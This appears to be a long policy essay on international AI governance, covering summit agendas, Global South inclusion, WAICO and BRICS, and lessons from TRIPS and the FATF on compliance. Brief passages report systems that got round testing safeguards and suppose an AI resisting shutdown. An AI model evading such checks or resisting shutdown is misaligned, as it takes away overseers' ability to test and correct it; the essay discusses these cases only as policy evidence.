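Someone who thinks AI could soon cause a catastrophe will accept many omissions from the agenda to prevent it. The case for a narrow agenda depends heavily on how likely that catastrophe is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an uncontrolled AI system would kill a billion people, and an international agenda devoted to model risk would cut the chance of that by a tenth. If the chance over the next decade is 1%, the agenda saves a million lives on average. Suppose the same effort, spent on testing medical chatbots in neglected languages, would prevent 50,000 deaths. The narrow agenda then saves more lives if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

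Now suppose the agenda produces only a voluntary declaration, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth. The narrow agenda then does more good only if that chance is above 5%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about the agenda, if one of them doubts that a small group can do much to reduce it.

A small group is hardest to justify when it leaves out a major developer. China built about a third of the notable models released in 2025 but is not in the Network. Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's reply accepts his case for regulation but finds his preference for such a coalition unconvincing. Velasco and colleagues avoid the problem by including China in their proposed core group. If a small forum is justified because a few countries build the most capable models, it needs to include all of those countries.

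The evidence on timing has moved towards those who are worried. After the Paris summit in 2025, Anthropic predicted systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. A company selling AI has reasons to predict that, but governments have since grown alarmed too. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cited recent systems that had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which asks for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

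These incidents make loss of control more plausible in the near term but don't show how bad it would be. In the foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Vaishnaw writes that the frameworks for managing such risks are immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. Skeptics of the gravest dangers should reconsider if an AI system resists shutdown outside a test, or if attackers use AI to do something they plainly could not have done without it. People convinced of the dangers should worry somewhat less if developers find a control method that outside experts repeatedly fail to break, including on later, more capable models.

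### Do the two kinds of work compete?

Iluobe and Selvan think the trade-off is "largely artificial". They separate near-term risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from longer-term ones, such as extreme concentration of power and systems that pursue harmful goals. Near-term risks can worsen longer-term ones, because disinformation weakens democratic oversight, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Iluobe and Selvan also reject the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that have already met basic needs, since disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa.

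Critics of a narrow agenda are right that the risks are connected, but staff time is limited. An evaluator who spends a month adapting prompts into Hausa cannot spend that month testing a model's hacking skills. However, the Network's multilingual tests exposed weaknesses that English-only tests would have missed, so at least some of the work critics want makes tests of model risk more accurate.

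It is hard to blame development and rights for the summits' move away from safety, because supporters of rights also lost leaders' attention to the people selling AI. Alanoca and Okolo argue that solidarity and the effects of AI on society were never central to the summits and now seem to have lost their place altogether, as the focus moves towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) similarly reports a shift from safety to the spread and adoption of AI, with American officials in New Delhi promoting exports of chips, cloud services and models.

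Institutes could settle more of this dispute by publishing how much staff time each subject took and which tests they postponed. Critics would have reason to accept a shorter list of subjects if the records showed that testing in more languages had delayed checks on a dangerous model. Supporters of the narrow agenda ought to change their position if adding languages takes few resources and keeps exposing failed safeguards.

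### Must more members mean more subjects?

Adan argues for inviting more countries, which does not require adding more subjects. She gives five reasons: AI abilities will spread, early participants are likelier to stay committed, excluded countries may join rival coalitions, they have useful expertise, and they deserve a say in rules that will affect them. She cites two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, as warnings about exclusion. They are imperfect examples, because France's withdrawal helped end the first and the European Parliament voted down the second. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for inclusion is that a regime must be global to work. All of these reasons would apply even to a body that discussed only loss of control.

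Some researchers concerned with the Global South support a narrow focus on highly capable AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) examined the role of these countries in governance aimed at preventing global catastrophe. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argued that concern about AI in general is not enough. They say national rules offer limited protection because people can reach a blocked model through a virtual private network and the data centres running it may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies.

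They cover a narrow set of systems but a wide range of harms, including lost export jobs, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the subordination of local cultures and mass death. Bletchley narrowed both the systems and the harms, and critics often treat that as the only way to narrow the agenda. A body could study only the most capable models and still ask how they would affect call-centre workers in Manila.

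Membership and emphasis also vary separately among existing bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) charts 15 bodies and texts by how many states can take part and by whether they stress rights and safety or sovereignty and development. The UN's bodies are open to all states but fall near the middle on emphasis. The BRICS group of emerging economies has few members, but its statement stresses development.

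In practice, however, new members usually bring new subjects. Iluobe and Selvan assessed the AI strategies of 13 African countries and rated the emphasis on development as high in all of them. They rated attention to safety as low in six and high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements from reading the documents, which governments write partly to attract investors. Still, a body that admitted all 13 governments and let them vote freely would probably spend more time on development.

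Adding members can also change very little. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a scientist who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes officials from poor countries holding senior posts there while their own countries lacked trained experts. It counts more than two-thirds of the UN Panel's members as coming from the Global North or holding a second nationality there. Counting every dual national as northern inflates the figure, but the concern about home institutions is sound, because a delegate with no laboratory at home has to rely on someone else's evidence, whatever is on the agenda.

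The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty with a narrow agenda can attract a wide membership. Every UN member has joined it, and its subject has stayed narrow. It gave developing countries extra time to comply and a fund to help them replace the banned chemicals, so its agenda included capacity-building, but only for that purpose.

Barbados and the UN planned something similar for AI. Their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 was to discuss a common framework for managing risks, with a second roundtable on access, inclusion and languages. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, who said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Helping to create more such teams would serve both a narrow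 and a broad agenda. By then 32 states had signed the Finnish call, up from 21 in September.

If many developing countries sign and ask mainly for this kind of help, critics will have less reason to say that a narrow agenda serves only rich countries. If they insist on computing power or open models before they will discuss controls, supporters of a narrow agenda will have to bargain over subjects they wanted to leave out. Coalitions of civil society groups already want much more. In a *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* and the Global South Alliance, they asked the UN Dialogue for a Global South-led approach to AI based on rights, development and respect for the planet's limits, so a few more incident response teams would not satisfy them.

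## Can the methods used on intellectual property work for AI?

The methods that worked for developing countries in the patent disputes have put access to AI on several international agendas, but they have had little effect on how governments and companies test the most capable models. Developing countries also now need different things from the other side and have different things to offer.

### Moving to a friendlier forum

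The UN General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, put capacity gaps and open models on the Dialogue's agenda. Before the Doha declaration, governments could take resolutions from health and human rights bodies back to the WTO, where they were also members. Kenya has a seat in the Network, as its only African member, but most developing countries do not, so they cannot raise the points they made in Geneva at the meetings where officials write testing guidance.

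China has built a forum of its own. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The total had reached 38 by August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A European project that follows Chinese standards names 37 of them in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*:

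| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
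| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

No member of the G7 or the EU is on the list, and neither is India. Any state may apply, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The members' Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, so China has no formal veto. Companies and individuals may contribute to the budget if the Council approves. Like the UN Dialogue, WAICO deals only with civilian AI.

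The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first signatory to do so. Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with three members, two of which would make a quorum.

WAICO's stated purposes include dealing with AI's risks, but its work will start with capacity-building, a service that matches countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for the UN. A health ministry in Zambia might use the service to find a diagnostic tool, and a Chinese company might use it to find a customer. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the 134 members of the Group of 77 shared them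 equally, each would get seven or eight a year.

Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had few African members, which its membership list contradicts. They thought China had so far helped other countries build capacity mainly by releasing open models, and less through diplomatic promises.

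It is also unclear whose forum WAICO is. The United States, a powerful state, moved patents to the GATT, and weaker states followed. WAICO began in a similar way, as Magliveras says one state devised the project and has so far carried it out. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the rules or simply adopt Chinese standards.

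China's guiding idea is digital sovereignty, meaning each country chooses its own path in technology. This appeals to governments tired of adopting other people's rules. It offers less to people whose own government has wrongly cut off their benefits, because it also discourages outsiders from asking about their cases.

BRICS has no secretariat and works by consensus. Its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance at their Rio summit (BRICS, 2025). In May 2026 its foreign ministers said they valued cooperation on AI as a way to improve access to AI resources, according to TV BRICS's *BRICS ministers of foreign affairs adopt joint statement*. At the September summit, leaders called for more representation of developing countries in global decisions, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). On AI, People's Daily's *BRICS leaders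 adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) mentions only its "immense opportunities" for growth and development.

BRICS members disagree on where to take AI. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia followed China into WAICO, but India stayed out, possibly for security reasons, according to The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). The article warns that India could become isolated. India may equally have decided that it would gain little from a body based in Shanghai because it can host its own summit.

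The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by June 2026. Stanciuc reports that in August Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Competition between two powers gives such countries a choice they did not have over TRIPS, but only as long as both powers allow it.

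### Building a coalition

The Group of 77 bargained as a bloc over the terms of the Dialogue, but its statement in Geneva left out human rights, on which its members disagree. The African Union adopted a common AI strategy in 2024, but its members have not all joined the same forums. Thirteen of the 55 signed the WAICO agreement.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, think developing countries are unlikely to form a single bloc soon. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai and sort these countries into four types:

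- Most African Union members put development first.
- The countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, balance competing sets of rules.
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the means to seek independence in technology and regulation.
- Island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean rely heavily on regional organisations and the UN.

Cai and Guan attribute these differences mainly to capability, because a government's computing power, skills, money and institutions limit what it can choose. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. Cai and Guan expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, local-language data and AI in public services.

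Fudan published the report for the Shanghai conference at which Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The doubts it raises about the unity of the Global South were inconvenient there, which makes them more credible. WAICO's membership also supports them. Of the four countries the report classes as seeking independence, only Brazil signed.

The forecast is less discouraging than it sounds. The Doha coalition and the alliance behind the Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind readers each succeeded on a single issue. The broader WIPO Development Agenda won a unanimous vote but led to much less practical change.

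### Recasting the issue

The campaign for AIDS medicines reframed a trade dispute as a question of life and death. Two attempts to change the terms of the AI debate have gone furthest, and one of them treats lack of access as a danger in itself. In Geneva, China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

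This argument has spread widely because agreeing with it requires little of governments. But access to AI can grow without AI becoming safer. A clinic that starts using a chatbot is exposed to its mistakes, and a programme that counts only connected clinics will not record them. The tests in more languages that companies committed to in New Delhi could reveal some of those mistakes.

The other attempt concerns children. In June 2026, G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva. In New Delhi, Narendra Modi had raised the protection of children, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*. Few governments will publicly oppose protecting children, just as few wanted to argue against AIDS patients.

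The G7 text aims at a common framework among advanced economies. Developing countries could add the question of whether the safeguards that protect a child who writes in English also work in Amharic. That question is as specific as the one at Doha, and an institute could test it. But a campaign about children would do little for an adult refused credit.

### Hosting

Hosting gives a developing country more control over an AI agenda than it ever had over a trade round. The host of a WTO ministerial meeting cannot choose the subject, because members negotiate the texts in advance, whereas India chose all seven themes of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi.

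A host controls the agenda for about a year. The principles in the New Delhi declaration are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes, and nothing obliges Switzerland, the next host, to keep India's themes. A host can extend its influence by starting a project that continues after the summit, as India did by backing a new research network.

### Producing their own evidence

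The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations, began on 20 February 2026 during the New Delhi summit. It has no formal link to the intergovernmental Network. Its founding partners are the Global Center for AI Governance, the International Innovation Corps, ITS Rio in Brazil, and two Indian organisations, Digital Futures Lab and a centre for responsible AI at the technical university IIT Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said many countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, so independent groups would have to show what laboratory tests miss.

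Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) sets out its five projects:

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms to women and girls, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information serve doctors and other clinicians

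At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why the health project matters. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. If the network measured how often leading models make this mistake, it would have something like the price comparison that helped the AIDS campaign, and companies would find it harder to dismiss than a handful of striking examples.

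Masakhane, an African language project, works on only about 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful local testing to thousands of languages and keep paying for it. Microsoft promised support, and an Indian official who had helped develop the idea hoped the network would help companies carry out the New Delhi commitments. Microsoft and the official could both make the network more effective, but both have an interest in what it finds. None of the five projects focuses on people wrongly excluded from welfare, which would mean examining governments.

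In their agenda for AI safety in Africa, Segun, Adams and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute, tests covering at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. CSIS reported $10 million a year as a typical budget for an institute in the intergovernmental Network in 2024. If African Union members shared that cost equally, each would pay about $180,000 a year. Recruiting specialists and persuading companies to grant access to unreleased models would be harder than funding the institute.

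### Where the comparison fails

TRIPS was binding, and a country that broke it could lose trade. Most international AI texts are not binding, so a government loses less when a summit ignores its concerns. It also has less to bargain with, because a host can publish a voluntary declaration without any particular government's signature, whereas the companies behind TRIPS needed the governments of India and Brazil to change their patent laws.

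The nearest counterparts to TRIPS are national rules with effects abroad. Cai and Guan point to the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for entering the European market, and to American controls on chip exports. Kenya had no vote on the EU law, but a start-up in Nairobi that sells to European customers may have to follow it, even if Kenya wins a place on a summit's agenda.

The two sets of rules also differ in whom they help and hurt. A patent that raises the price of a medicine moves money from patients in Zambia to a company abroad, so weakening the rule can leave Zambians better off. A rule that stops models from helping people make a pathogen protects people in Lusaka as well as London. Some safety rules, however, resemble patents. If governments banned open models above a certain level of ability, American companies could go on selling closed ones, while a Zambian university would lose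 a free tool. The lessons of TRIPS therefore apply best to disputes over access to AI and least well to loss of control.

Drug companies had to work through governments to change foreign law, whereas AI companies decide for themselves which languages to support and who may use a model. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the New Delhi launch that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". He meant that even many rich countries lack control.

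Companies also choose which meetings to attend. Few large American technology firms appeared at the Shanghai conference. But the heads of several AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders in June, at a summit where India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt were among the invited partners. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic also sit with heads of state, including Rwanda's and Nigeria's, on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline, an easier subject for companies than outside testing because those people are potential customers.

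### What developing countries can withhold

At Doha, developing countries could hold up a new trade round. In AI they hold several smaller things that others want:

| Asset | Who wants it | What weakens it as a bargaining tool |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Chip makers, and the governments in Pax Silica | Sellers compete, and a ban on exports costs the seller income |
| Data in local languages | Developers who want new markets | Companies already collect data from the people who use their services |
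| Users | AI companies | Blocking a service harms its users, many of whom can get round the block |
| Government contracts | Companies that sell to hospitals, schools and tax offices | Many budgets are small |

Government contracts look most promising, because a buyer can set conditions without an international agreement. Aneja called procurement an important way to shape the market. Cai and Guan want contracts that leave a government free to switch suppliers.

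Governments with small budgets could have more leverage over AI companies if they required the same test. Suppose a proper test of a medical assistant in Swahili costs $300,000 and Kenya's contract is worth $1 million. The test would take 30% of the company's revenue from the contract, so the company might refuse to do it. If Tanzania and Uganda offered contracts of the same size and accepted the same test, the share would fall to 10%. This requirement would cover only AI that governments buy, not chatbots that patients download themselves.

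Competition between suppliers gives buyers more bargaining power. Tanner and colleagues report that some firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. But suppliers can withhold access too. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Because even US allies have this worry, it could unite a wider group than the Global South.

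### Which reforms would help?

Reformers have suggested or tried several ways to open up agendas. WIPO's experience can help show how much each would do this in AI.

| Reform | Experience at WIPO | Likely value in AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | A majority did not stop others from shrinking developing countries' demands | High in the Network, where members write the guidance; low where a host writes the text |
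| Travel funds | A voluntary fund for Indigenous delegates ran out of money for a time in the 2010s | Necessary, but unreliable if it depends on donations |
| A right to propose items | 111 proposals became 45 weaker recommendations | High, if someone must answer each proposal |
| Co-chairs from different regions | A single chair's selection largely matched what developed countries supported | Moderate; it guards against a one-sided draft but favours subjects both chairs can accept |
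| A capacity fund | Advice seldom explained the freedom that TRIPS allowed | High, if recipients choose what it pays for |
| A separate development committee | Other committees stopped reporting on development | Low, unless it has a say over the main budget |

A right to propose agenda items would fill the largest gap. Countries outside the Network have no regular way to request a test, and a summit host does not have to explain why it left a subject out. The Network could accept proposals from outsiders and publish its reasons for each decision without admitting new members. If Ethiopia asked for a test in Tigrinya, the Network might answer that none of its staff speak the language. Ethiopia or a donor could then offer translators, and the Network would need a better reason to refuse again.

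Supporters of a narrow agenda could fairly object that too many requests would take evaluators away from urgent work. Allowing each of the UN's five regional groups one proposal a year would limit the burden. The body would also need a deadline for answering each proposal, since developing countries at WIPO waited seven years for a standing agenda item on development.

Cai and Guan would put building developing countries' capacity ahead of giving them seats. They argue that it is easy to add these countries to a list of signatories, but that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and obtain computing power. WIPO's record supports this view but also gives reason for caution about who designs the help. Officials trained by China or by an American company may learn to use that supplier's models without learning how to test them. A fund that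 paid for a country's own evaluators would also give the country something to contribute to the Network.

Their proposal for a separate summit on AI capability and development is riskier. It could attract money and attention, but it would give the safety bodies an excuse to send every question about development there, as WIPO's other committees did. WAICO could end up in the same role, discussing access while a smaller group writes the tests. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras raised a related worry in New Delhi when he asked the many new AI safety networks to coordinate and avoid competing.

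One way round this is to put everything in one organisation. The legal site Völkerrechtsblog has published a proposal for an international AI body that would harmonise safety standards, collect incident reports, coordinate enforcement and help transfer technology to developing countries. But WIPO is a single organisation responsible for technology transfer, and its members still left development mostly to one committee. A new body would need a rule that the people who write its safety standards must also deal with proposals about languages and local conditions. The Network could adopt that rule before it finishes its next guidance, which covers AI agents.

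## Does being left out make countries less likely to comply?

Many proposals for opening up an agenda assume that governments will carry out rules they helped shape and neglect rules that others wrote. The best evidence comes from patents and financial crime, two fields where a few rich countries wrote the rules for everybody else. Most countries left out of the drafting passed the laws anyway, largely because they would have lost trade or credit by refusing. They differed much more in what they did with those laws afterwards. There is almost no such evidence for AI, because AI agreements place few duties on countries outside the groups that write them.

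### From signature to practice

Compliance means acting as an agreement requires, and a government can stop short of it at several points. Suppose a country signs a statement saying that developers must let outside experts test their models before release. Its parliament then has to pass a law, and a regulator has to hire testers and eventually delay a popular product. If the country does nothing after signing, it still looks cooperative in a list of signatories. Many academic studies would also treat it as cooperative if it passed the law but never hired the testers, because researchers find it easier to count laws than to watch officials at work.

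A body is legitimate, in the sense that affects behaviour, when governments believe it has the right to set rules. A finance ministry may deny that right but obey because it fears losing access to foreign banks, while a health ministry may accept it but lack the staff to comply. The level of compliance therefore doesn't prove whether states accept a body's authority.

### Why exclusion might matter, and why it might not

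The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their agreements, partly because negotiating gives each state a chance to fit the text to its interests. They blamed most failures on unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that reforms take, and thought help and discussion worked better than punishment.

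If they are right, a government left out of the negotiation has less reason to comply. Its officials never argued for the rule, so few of them will defend it when the budget shrinks. The rule may also suit the countries that wrote it but fit badly elsewhere. For example, a reporting duty may assume that every country has a regulator with trained engineers. A dissatisfied government may put its effort into a rival forum. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the related argument that export controls on AI technology weaken other countries' ability and willingness to take part in safety work.

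But a state can comply without having had any say. It may fear sanctions, want access to a large market, or worry about how lenders and neighbours will see it. A small exporter follows the product rules of its biggest customer whether or not anyone consulted it.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most agreements, but thought this was often because the agreements demanded so little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement tempts each member to cheat, so it needs a credible punishment, while a shallow one needs no enforcement. Giving more countries a voice would not remove that temptation, and it might produce a shallower agreement that everybody can easily keep.

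### TRIPS: laws on time, with different contents

Developing countries had little control over the drafting of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, so it is a useful case for studying the effects of exclusion. *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* (2000), by J. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler, used the costs of World Bank projects to estimate what countries would spend to carry out TRIPS and the WTO agreements on customs valuation and food and plant safety. The estimate for a typical developing country was about $150 million, a full year's development budget for many of the poorest. Mexico spent more than $30 million on intellectual property alone. Finger and Schuler also thought that poor countries felt no ownership of the reforms and saw them as "imposed in an imperial way".

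The estimate is rough, because the projects modernised whole services and so probably cost more than the rules required. In 1996, UNCTAD estimated that Bangladesh would need about $250,000 to draft new intellectual property laws and a little over $1 million a year to run the system. Neither estimate includes the larger burden of patents, which falls on patients and health budgets through higher prices.

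Countries passed the laws despite the cost. Deere Birkbeck traced these laws from 1995 to 2007 in an earlier book, *The Implementation Game* (2009, published under the name Carolyn Deere), and found that some of the weakest countries went further than TRIPS required. The African Intellectual Property Organization, which runs a common patent system for mostly French-speaking states, revised its rules in 1999. Most of its members were among the poorest countries and could have waited years, but they adopted strict standards and left themselves less freedom than TRIPS allowed to import cheaper versions of patented goods.

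Deere Birkbeck attributes this partly to outside pressure and partly to who advised the governments. They had few specialists of their own and left the matter to the regional office, which worked closely with WIPO and French officials and depended on patent and trade mark fees for its income. Having no voice in Geneva did not make these states resist. The shortage of expertise that had weakened them in the negotiations also made them easier to influence afterwards.

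Kenneth Shadlen's *Coalitions and Compliance* (2017) compares three larger countries that all had to introduce drug patents:

| Country | What it did | What Shadlen's account stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Adopted strong drug patents in 1991, before TRIPS existed | Exporters wanted a trade agreement with the United States |
| Brazil | Gave up most of its transition period in 1996, then loosened the system by giving its health regulator a role in patent decisions | Exporters feared American sanctions; health officials gained influence later |
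| Argentina | Waited until 2000 and kept close to the minimum | Strong local drug companies resisted, even after Washington withdrew half of the country's trade preferences in 1997 |

Argentina and Brazil both belonged to the group of ten countries that tried to keep patents off the agenda, but they behaved differently after they lost. Exclusion cannot explain the difference. Shadlen looks at which companies in each country had the most to gain or lose, and how much each country depended on the American market.

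India complied only after the United States won a WTO case against it in 1997, and it introduced full drug patents on the 2005 deadline. But its parliament added a clause refusing patents on new forms of known medicines unless they work better, and in 2013 the Supreme Court used it to reject a patent on Novartis's cancer drug Glivec. Most African members lacked the lawyers and drug industry that allowed India to limit the agreement's effects while keeping to it.

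No government left the WTO over TRIPS. Members postponed the deadline for complying where the rules fitted worst, and the general deadline for the poorest countries has moved from 2006 to 2034. This is closer to the delay Chayes and Chayes would expect than to open defiance.

Still, TRIPS can't show whether being left out makes countries less likely to comply. Most developing countries had little influence over the text, so there is no good comparison group for judging whether more influence would have led them to enforce it better.

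### The financial blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) offers a clearer test because it divided countries into members and outsiders. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its standards are recommendations rather than treaty obligations. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 countries and territories outside its membership and named 23 as uncooperative, including the Philippines, Nauru and the Cook Islands, which had taken no part in writing the standards. By October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough for the FATF to remove them from the list.

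Julia Morse studied a later version of the list in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). From 2010 the FATF used published evaluations to decide which countries to examine for listing, mainly those that did badly on at least ten of 16 important standards. Morse found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with FATF standards faster than others did, especially when they depended on international finance. The FATF itself can do little to listed countries, but banks read the list and become slower and more expensive for them to deal with.

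The cost of listing can be large. In a 2021 IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was added to the FATF's "grey list" of states under closer monitoring. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the estimate may include some of those effects.

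Jason Sharman, an Australian political scientist, studied small financial centres such as Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu. In *The Money Laundry* (2011), he concluded that poor countries had copied a standard package of anti-money-laundering laws to escape blacklisting and reassure foreign investors. He found that the laws were expensive and that there was little sign they reduced crime.

That result would fit the idea that outsiders comply only on paper, but a later experiment complicates that idea. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed some 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, sending more than 7,400 messages across 182 countries. FATF standards require such firms to find out who their customers are. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none.

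Firms in tax havens, many of which were former targets of the blacklist, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms did especially badly. So the countries with the most influence over the standard followed this rule less well than many of the countries that had it forced on them. Pressure seems to have worked better than a say in setting the standard, at least for a rule that outsiders could check with an email.

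An AI body would find this hard to copy. The FATF relies on thousands of banks that have their own reasons to avoid a risky country, and on evaluators who can assess banking laws. Cloud companies or chip makers might one day refuse customers in a listed country, as banks do, but no AI safety body publishes such a list. If one did, a developing country could be penalized under standards it had no part in writing, as Nauru was.

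### Do fair procedures change behaviour?

In *Equality Matters* (2012), Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman rated peace agreements from civil wars for fair procedure, such as openness and proper representation, and for fair terms. Agreements reached through fair procedures tended to treat the parties equally, and agreements based on equality lasted longer. The equal terms accounted for the link between fair procedure and lasting peace, even when one side was much stronger.

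If the result carries over, reserved seats and consultations will improve compliance mainly when they change what the text gives the governments invited. But warring parties in one country are very different from 193 states discussing software. Albin and Druckman reached a similar conclusion about trade in *Procedures Matter* (2014), where fairer talks tended to produce more effective agreements. Their study is more about reaching an agreement than about whether governments later kept it.

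Losing legitimacy doesn't necessarily weaken an organisation either. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), by Thomas Sommerer, Hans Agné, Fariborz Zelli and Bart Bes, used media reports to track public challenges to 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. It found that a crisis could weaken an organisation's finances, institutions and decision-making, or strengthen them by mobilising supporters and reformers, depending on who was protesting and how the organisation worked. The book examines the WTO closely. Developing countries' anger over their exclusion contributed to the failure of its Seattle meeting in 1999, and two years later its members agreed the Doha declaration on medicines.

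Sommerer and colleagues measured what happened to organisations, so their results cannot show whether a government that distrusts an organisation ignores its rules. Few studies follow one state from its complaint about procedure to its later conduct.

### The insiders who refused in Paris

The best-known refusals in AI diplomacy came from two countries with plenty of influence. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, although Britain had started the summit series. A British spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

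China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul declaration, and then signed in Paris, according to the history of British AI policy in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). It was left out of the Network throughout. The United States and Britain were consulted but did not sign in Paris. All three governments seem to have judged each text by its content and their own interests.

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States nevertheless made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so a powerful state can reject a broad agenda and still cooperate on the one item it wants.

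### How companies kept their Seoul promises

Companies have made the most checkable promises so far. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Before the Paris summit, signatories were to publish frameworks setting out their thresholds for severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

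Many were late or incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported soon after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. Compliance then improved. The evaluation group METR lists the position later in 2025 in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
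| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
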